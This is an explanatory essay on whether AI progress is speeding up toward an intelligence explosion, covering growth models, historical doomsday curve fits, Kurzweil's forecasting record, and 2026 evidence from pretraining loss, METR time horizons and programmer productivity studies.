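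The same records support opposite conclusions because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when one thing can replace another. But the leading models grew so quickly that an experiment on a nearly full-size model became more expensive relative to wages. If the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments even as the price rose, they probably couldn't use more researchers instead.

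The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Staff numbers come from a commercial database and some wages from company accounts. Whitfill and Wu filled in the other wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and they guessed which chips each company was using. Their only source for research compute was a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, from which they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed.

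A direct test would be whether small experiments can show what will work at full size. If a trial on a model a thousandth of the size is enough, a company can run a thousand times as many trials. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, though such experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, even a thousandfold gain would not remove the bottleneck if it happened only once. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from smaller and smaller trials.

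### Before AI does all the research

Most of these calculations start from the day when AI can do all AI research. Two papers from autumn 2026 cover the period before that, when companies can already collect data.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the feedback must be for progress to accelerate without more people or compute. The strength of the feedback is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities multiplied by the effect of those abilities on the search for better algorithms, so if either effect is small, the feedback is weaker. They therefore reject Good's claim that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" produce an explosion, since machines could do all the research and still make slower and slower progress if the feedback is too weak.

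Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculate that progress accelerates by itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched, and this figure appears to be rising. The index scores are measurements, but the 9% is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and they describe the uncertainty in both the data and the model as vast. A figure below 15% doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion soon. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects one in 2027, according to the title of a November update that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

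Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the usual equation combines. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on research tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, which seems right.

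In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less compute, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and there are no extra AI researchers to do them.

Each kind of progress has its own ratio that must exceed 1. Each year, AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while the research staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07, just above 1. The ratio for capability is 3.45.

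Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli says this figure reflects the ranges chosen for the inputs and is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations give stronger support to the result that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of them.

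The inputs vary a good deal in quality:

- Staff growth comes from company headcounts.
- For capability, Tadepalli uses how long people took to complete 96 test tasks, and how quickly the length of task that AI can complete half the time has grown. Both are measurements, but turning them into a share of all research requires an assumption about how much work lies in longer tasks.
- How well one research task can substitute for another is a value from a different economic model.
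- Efficiency growth is the least certain. The four sources range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year, and knowing the true figure would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

The model's most serious gap is that it leaves out the compute that experiments need. It therefore can't help settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If their second estimate is right, an intelligence explosion could fail to happen even with both of Tadepalli's ratios above 1.

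### Chance and the date

For a given set of inputs, the usual equation gives a single date for the singularity. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead model improvements as arriving at random, with an average wait that shrinks as AI gets better. They prove that this randomness affects when growth becomes singular but not whether it does, since growth always becomes singular if λ exceeds β and never does otherwise.

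As an illustration, Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' values and suppose that each improvement doubles A. The singularity then comes 19 months from the start on average, with a 5% chance that it comes within 10 months and a 5% chance that it takes longer than 32. They measured none of these inputs, and they chose the size of an improvement themselves. Smaller and more frequent improvements would make the date more predictable.

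The forecast's uncertainty also never shrinks relative to the time remaining. When the average wait for the next doubling is one month, the remaining time is 4.2 months on average, with a 90% range from 2.1 to 7.1 months. When the average wait is one week, the figures are the same, but in weeks. A government that needs twelve months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time would have to start while the average wait was still at least 5.6 months. With Chan and colleagues' starting value of 4.5 months, it would already be too late to have that chance.

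Forecasters don't know how far λ exceeds β, though all of this assumes they do. If the difference is 0.39, the solution to the smooth version of the equation reaches infinity in about 17 months. If it is 0.0039, that takes about 139 years. Li and colleagues show that when the difference might be arbitrarily close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, even if everyone agrees that λ is larger.

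They also reach a conclusion close to Ord's by a different method. If each improvement takes a fixed time, however short, to start helping with research, growth never reaches a singularity.

An acceleration might be hard to recognise while it is happening. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer would have to see to tell accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. If each improvement doubles A and the error rate is 5%, their approximate formula gives about eight. On Chan and colleagues' timetable, eight doublings take nearly 17 of the 19 months. The calculation assumes an ideal observer who knows the starting pace and sees every improvement when it happens, but real observers see only what the companies choose to publish, such as papers and product releases.

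## Long-run growth data and the record of past predictions

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated in the journal Science that the human population would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They had fitted a curve to historical population estimates, and it matched them very well. That day has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. Later writers have fitted similar curves to world economic output, and these reach infinity in the middle of this century, so the reasons the first prediction failed are relevant to the later ones.

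### The doomsday formula

The 1960 paper used 24 estimates of world population, starting from the time of Christ. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that N is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each time the remaining time halves, the population doubles. By the end of 2025 it should have been doubling every six months, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*.

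The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way, as the biologist Joel Cohen pointed out in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

The table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with the real population. The last column gives the growth rate the formula implies at that time.

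| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |

The formula's population estimate was about 7% too low in 1960 and more than three times too high in 2020. Writers disagree about when it failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it held up until about 1993, and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. But *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

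Looking at growth rates instead of totals explains most of the disagreement. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula predicted that growth would reach 2.1% by 1980 and keep rising. The total stayed close to the curve for years after that, because the population had risen above it in the 1960s and totals change slowly. The growth rate showed that the formula was failing more than a decade before the total did.

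Von Foerster and his colleagues explained the curve by arguing that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can cooperate, so a larger population might master its environment better and grow even faster. This gives the equation for growth to infinity, with an exponent of about 2. They expected technology to keep up with population growth, and wrote that their descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

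Cohen says that von Foerster overlooked that people might choose to have fewer children. That is a little unfair. The formula has no term for such a choice, but the paper ends by proposing that society hold the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls von Foerster telling him that the paper was a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act.

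Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that the doomsday curve fits only the years from about 1700 to 2000, and that it reaches infinity in 2030. Growth before 1700 follows a slower curve, which reaches infinity in 3130. A forecast made in 1700 would therefore have put doomsday 1,100 years later than one made in 2000. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Families have since become smaller, and population growth no longer points to a doomsday date.

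### From population to economic output

The economist Michael Kremer gave the feedback between population and technology a firmer basis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can benefit from each invention because using an idea doesn't use it up. For most of history, better technology mainly let the population grow instead of making people richer, and some of the extra people became inventors.

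Kremer used data going back a million years and found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in step with population for most of that time. He also used a natural experiment from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas separated the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the joined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have ended up with the most advanced technology and the smallest with the least. By 1500 the regions ranked in that order. The sample is small, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. Still, the comparison tests the mechanism, which curve fitting cannot do. In Kremer's model, birth rates eventually fall as people get richer, so the acceleration ends.

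Roodman, then working for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Because wars, plagues and inventions affect growth unpredictably, he built randomness into the model. Each run produces a different history, and most of the real figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated ones.

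Starting from 2019, output in the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output only possible, but the model still made it almost certain. The version he posted in 2026, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives the same median year.

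The 16-year range accounts for chance and imprecise estimates, but not for the possibility that the model is wrong, and there are signs that it is. Roodman fitted the model to the data before each date and used it to predict the next figure. Compared with the predictions, output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and surprisingly low at every date since 1990. The smooth version of his curve implies that the world economy should now be growing by about 8% a year, but it is growing by about 3%. The same kind of gap opened between the doomsday formula and population growth around 1980, although a burst of growth from AI could still close the gap in output.

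The output figures also depend heavily on the population figures. Most people before 1800 lived close to subsistence, so estimates of world output for that period are largely population estimates multiplied by a low income. The figure for 10,000 BC, for example, is 4 million people times $400 per person. A model that fits twelve thousand years of output is therefore mostly fitting the population history again, and only the last two centuries add separate economic data.

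In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette fitted both population and economic data and arrived at another date.

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | Population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s | 2026 ± 5.5 years |
| Yakovenko | Population, 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
| Roodman | Economic output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 years |
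| Johansen and Sornette | Population and economic indices, to about 2000 | 2052 ± 10 years |
| Yakovenko | Population, 10,000 BC to 1700 | 3130 |

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Robin Hanson modelled growth since 10,000 BC differently and put a switch to much faster growth around 2150. One reason the predicted dates vary is that such data determine the shape of a curve much more precisely than its end date. Yakovenko points out that Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 as the date when the curve reaches infinity and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three are close enough to 1 that the same simple curve could describe the data.

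### What a good fit can support

These fits are good evidence against the idea that steady growth is the natural state of the world economy. Growth of 3% a year would have been unthinkable in the Middle Ages, and someone in 1700 who assumed that past growth would continue would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Roodman adds that standard economic theory explains acceleration more easily than constant growth. If people can invest in technology as well as in factories, schooling and children, output feeds back into everything that produces it. In his simplest example, doubling all these inputs quadruples output, because there is twice as much of everything and better technology makes it twice as productive. The larger output then pays for a tripling of the inputs in the next generation, and output rises ninefold.

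A curve can fit past growth even if the process that produced that growth has stopped. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) tries to reconcile the fact that world output has accelerated over 10,000 years with the fact that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150. For most of history, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children, so extra output no longer led to faster population growth. Countries have kept adding researchers, though, by moving more of their people into research.

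AI could restore the feedback loop if money can buy chips that do the work of researchers. Whether it can depends on what AI is able to do, which we can't infer from Roman population figures. The long-run growth record makes it less far-fetched that such AI would cause explosive economic growth, but it gives no reason to expect such AI by 2047.

The infinity is the least credible part of these models. Roodman reads it as a sign that the model stops working at some point, because new technology takes time to spread and the economy depends on natural resources. When he added resources that growth uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

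In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for signs of an approaching growth explosion in recent data. He modelled an economy in which computing can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, cheaper computing takes over more and more of production, and growth keeps accelerating. As the explosion approaches, productivity should grow faster each year, the prices of capital goods should fall faster, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers should climb towards 100%.

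Only two of seven such indicators pointed toward a singularity in the 2015 version, according to Futurism, a technology news site. Productivity growth, perhaps the most important of them, was slowing. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the version he published in 2021, interprets this as not before 2100.

His tests are better evidence than a curve fitted to ancient history, because each could have come out the other way. But they detect change slowly. National statistics would barely register AI systems that speed up research inside a few companies, and his data predate systems that can do such research. The results rule out an economic singularity that was already well under way in the 2010s, but they provide much less evidence about one that might begin in a laboratory.

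### Kurzweil's charts

One of the two kinds of chart behind Ray Kurzweil's case for accelerating change shows how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy in each year since 1900. The line rises steadily through five technologies, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off, and a new one took over. Prices and speeds are measurable, so the chart is fairly solid evidence about computing, though not about intelligence. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, objects to extending such lines. He argues that if the whole process is one large S-shaped curve, only about a hundredfold increase remains at the point where growth seems about to explode.

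In the other chart, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, showing how long ago each one occurred against how long the next took to arrive. With both axes on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line that runs down to the present, as if major events were arriving faster and faster.

Critics reply that the choice of milestones produces the line. Suppose someone lists five events, from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes whatever the events were. Anyone who knows more about recent times will tend to write a list like this, with the telephone and the radio as separate entries and tens of millions of years of animal evolution as one. A scholar making such a list in 1500 would have found history speeding up towards 1500.

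Kurzweil answered the suspicion that he had picked events to suit himself by combining fifteen lists of milestones from different sources, including an encyclopaedia and a natural history museum. Combining lists does not remove any bias that all the compilers share, and all of them were looking back from about the same moment. Modis, who drew up one of the lists, expected the rate of change to peak and then decline. Population and output are better measures because the rule for counting them is the same in every century. They show acceleration, but they also show the slowdown in population growth after 1968, which a list of milestones would miss.

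### How the dated predictions turned out

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has chapters describing life in 2009, 2019 and 2029, and the first two can now be checked. He graded his own predictions for 2009 in a 2010 report, *How My Predictions Are Faring*. Of 147 predictions, he judged 127 (86%) correct, 115 of them entirely and 12 "essentially", meaning that they came true within a couple of years. He judged 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

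Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, organised an independent check. He divided the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers, many from the internet forum LessWrong, to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A little over 40% of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", about half Kurzweil's own figure.

Much of that difference comes from how judges interpret words like "most" and "routinely". Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer. Dictation software existed by then, but nearly everyone still typed. A judge who asks whether the technology had arrived will grade the prediction more generously than one who asks whether most people used it, and Kurzweil has an obvious reason to grade his own predictions generously. The volunteers didn't have that reason, though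 many were interested in AI and none could check every claim thoroughly.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 and had 34 volunteers rate 105 predictions for 2019. The results were much worse. Only about a quarter of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true", and more than half were plain "false".

Many of the failed predictions were premature rather than absurd. Kurzweil expected people in 2019 to be forming relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers, which sounded far-fetched at the time and is ordinary now. His forecasts about the body look worse. He expected life expectancy in 2019 to exceed one hundred years, and no country is close to that.

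These percentages don't measure Kurzweil's skill, because they don't account for how difficult the predictions were. A forecaster can score 90% by predicting that computers will get smaller, and 40% might be excellent for a set of surprising claims. Measuring his skill would have required another forecaster to judge the same statements in 1999. The scores are still a reason to discount Kurzweil's account of his own record, and to add some years to his dates when a prediction requires many people to change their habits.

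#### Do forecasters expect AI within their own lifetimes?

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a wider group in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 AI predictions they collected, dating back to 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts' and like earlier ones that had already failed, which suggests that expertise wasn't helping.

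Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the common suspicion that people predict wonderful technology will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly named it after a computer scientist and a journalist who had noticed the pattern. The test compared each forecaster's predicted date with an estimate of when that forecaster would die. If the suspicion were right, the predicted dates should cluster shortly before the expected deaths, with younger forecasters giving later dates. Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster.

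The collection contains only published predictions, so it may overrepresent bold ones. But the result removes an easy reason for dismissing forecasts. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he openly hopes to be alive then. That hope may have influenced his dates, but forecasters in general do not seem to choose dates because they hope to live to see them.

### The 2029 date

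Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 was an outlier for most of the time since he made it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet him $20,000 that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2010 Chalmers still thought even 2040 was too early for human-level AI.

Kurzweil's date of 2029 for a machine to pass the Turing test no longer looks early. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat by text for five minutes with both a person and an AI. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Kapor and Kurzweil's rules are stricter, requiring two-hour interviews by each of three judges, but three years remain before the deadline. By August 2026 OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that its human staff worked. Li and colleagues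 recount that in September an OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce a singularity, in the mathematical sense, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

In the everyday sense of "human-level", AI in late 2026 is better than nearly everyone at some kinds of work and worse than most people at others, such as understanding what a video implies. If the remaining gaps close at close to the recent pace, the forecast of 2029, made thirty years ahead, will turn out to be about right.

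Kurzweil's reasons have held up less well than his date. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by around 2020. A graphics card that sold for $700 that year performed about 3 × 10¹³ per second in standard arithmetic, a few hundred times fewer. He also expected researchers to learn how to build AI by scanning the brain in detail, but today's systems learned mostly from text. If a prediction comes true for reasons other than the ones he gave, it lends little support to his next one, and his 2045 prediction depends directly on the hardware trend that was already behind schedule in 2020.

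## Measurements of whether AI progress is speeding up

On most measures that researchers track, AI has improved faster since about 2024 than before. Researchers disagree about whether progress sped up again in 2026, and no published measurement shows that AI's own help with research caused the faster progress. The disagreement became public between October and early December 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released findings that seem to contradict one another.

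### What the companies reported

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was writing most of Google's production code by then. But about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment.

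Six weeks later Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI now helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not say that this process runs without people.

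These statements are compatible, because AI can contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up. Suppose a company needs 30% more research every year to keep improving at the same rate, because the easy ideas run out. If AI supplies the extra 30%, it is a major factor in that year's gains, but the index still rises in a straight line. Kavukcuoglu was also describing a slightly later period, since Google released three more Gemini 4 models after the October report. Both statements also suited Google. An executive explaining a run of new products has a reason to make the method sound powerful, and finding rapid acceleration in the safety report would have raised awkward questions about releasing the model.

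The evidence from Anthropic is harder to judge. The company let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine internal data, and METR found that AI was accelerating the company's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

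### OpenAI's falling loss

The most striking figures came from OpenAI. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code or solving problems and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures only how well the model predicts text at the end of pretraining.

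Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to the fourth. They do this for every token in a text the model has not seen, take the negative logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower average means the model predicts the text better.

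OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These scores mean that the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. This gain may matter more than its size suggests, because most AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

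*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other fits put the later rate at four to ten times the earlier one. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it, would suggest a slowdown instead.

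The sevenfold figure depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. At 0.022 a year, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have taken more than three and a half years, but OpenAI made it in about one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 then scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. So OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly, stalled, and then improved quickly again.

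One explanation for the restart is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied a backlog of ordinary human research, rather than research done by AI. With plenty of unused compute as well, its loss would drop steeply for a while. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company's president described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together at once. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation but thinks it should be the default unless another explanation fits better, and I agree. If it is right, loss should return to a slower decline once the backlog runs out, whereas progress driven by ever-better AI researchers should continue at the same pace or speed up.

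The data have other weaknesses. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and OpenAI's scores may not correct for that. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs.

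Anthropic's curve gives weaker support. Kaplan (2026) published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because the loss had never stopped falling. The companies used different texts, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

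### Why the test scores did not bend

Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break in 2026. If AI became so much better at prediction that year, its scores on tests of ability might also have started rising faster.

Pretraining loss and capability scores can diverge because loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 149 on a capability index, up from 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to reason at length before answering. OpenAI therefore made a great deal of progress from 2023 to 2025 that its loss did not show, and a curve that starts from this period of flat loss exaggerates the change in 2026.

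The opposite question is why the index did not speed up once pretraining improved again. Three METR researchers suggested in a note on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the proportions in which OpenAI's models have gained from pretraining and reinforcement learning have changed. If, for example, reinforcement learning added 15 points to the index in 2025 and pretraining added none, and in 2026 reinforcement learning added 5 and pretraining 10, the index would rise by 15 points in both years even though the loss curve bent sharply. The researchers present this explanation as a hypothesis, and no one has yet measured the proportions.

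Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the index's rise had sped up earlier, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. One of the paper's four measures showed no acceleration, but it came from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions unlike those developers had been training models for.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread on LessWrong, later looked at each company separately. The slope for OpenAI's models roughly doubled in 2024, and the slope for Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Neither doubled twice. The blogger asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't simply be the same one, reasoning by reinforcement learning, arriving a year late. Many people attribute it instead to coding agents helping with research, but nobody offered that explanation for OpenAI's speed-up,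 because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

An intelligence explosion would require the slope to keep rising. A new method that raises it once, even by a large amount, is ordinary technological progress. The data contain only one break per company, so they can't yet distinguish a one-time increase from the first of several.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measurement rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete instead of by an abstract score. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of software tasks and measures the length of each task by how long it takes them. It then finds the task length at which a given AI system should succeed half the time, called the system's 50% time horizon. The AI system usually finishes a task several times faster than a person does.

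The table gives the horizons of some leading models. The first five come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and the last three from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which collects METR's later figures.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | METR's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
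| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 5.9 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. That is growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. Progress on this measure has therefore accelerated, though how much depends on the tasks used. With its previous, smaller set of tasks, METR had estimated a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

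Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, however short that time is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Doubling times have been shorter since then, which may be the start of super-exponential growth or a single change of slope when reasoning models arrived, as with the capability index.

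METR can no longer follow the trend with these tasks, because the best models now complete nearly all of them. It regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that much longer tasks are needed. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

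The tasks are also tidier than real work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. AI performance was substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that there is an enormous gap between AI's performance on tests and its performance at work. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish data on how their own staff use AI. Naam compared these data with the best model's horizon in September 2026, which was 26.7 hours at 80% reliability when extrapolated from capability scores. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes.

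The ratios overstate the gap. The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation into the range that METR calls unreliable. It is also for the best model from any company, and when Naam compares each company's figure with an estimate for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some requests at work are also impossible or leave out information the AI needs. If 15% of requests fail for these reasons, the AI must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which can greatly shorten the measured horizon. Even so, a thirtyfold gap is too large to ignore. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply.

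### Faster programmers and slower releases

Field studies and experiments can show whether AI makes people faster, while test scores show only what it can do alone. In the best-known experiment, run in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20%.

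That result describes tools that are now almost two years old, so it is now weak evidence of how AI affects programmers' work. It still shows that people can badly misjudge their own speed. Much of the evidence for faster research inside AI companies still consists of staff estimates, including the reports behind the 9% figure that Cunningham and colleagues used in their model.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found signs of a speed-up. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for programmers who had taken part before, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimated reduction was only 4%. By then, many programmers were unwilling to do tasks without AI and did not submit the tasks where they thought it would help most. The experiment therefore probably missed some of the largest gains, and METR decided to redesign it.

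Two studies from 2026 measured output in ordinary firms. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. But developers can meet such a target partly by splitting their work into smaller changes. Twice as many changes with the same share reversed also means twice as many reversals, and colleagues have to review every change.

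Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A calculation shows how a slow step could produce such figures. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%), everything else takes as long as before, and releases rise by 30%, then coding must have been about 36% of the original work. If AI then made coding instantaneous, the other 64% would remain, and releases could never exceed 1.56 times their old rate. The real limit may be higher, because coding activity is not the same as coding speed and 180% was the largest effect. AI can also learn to do some of the remaining work, such as testing and review.

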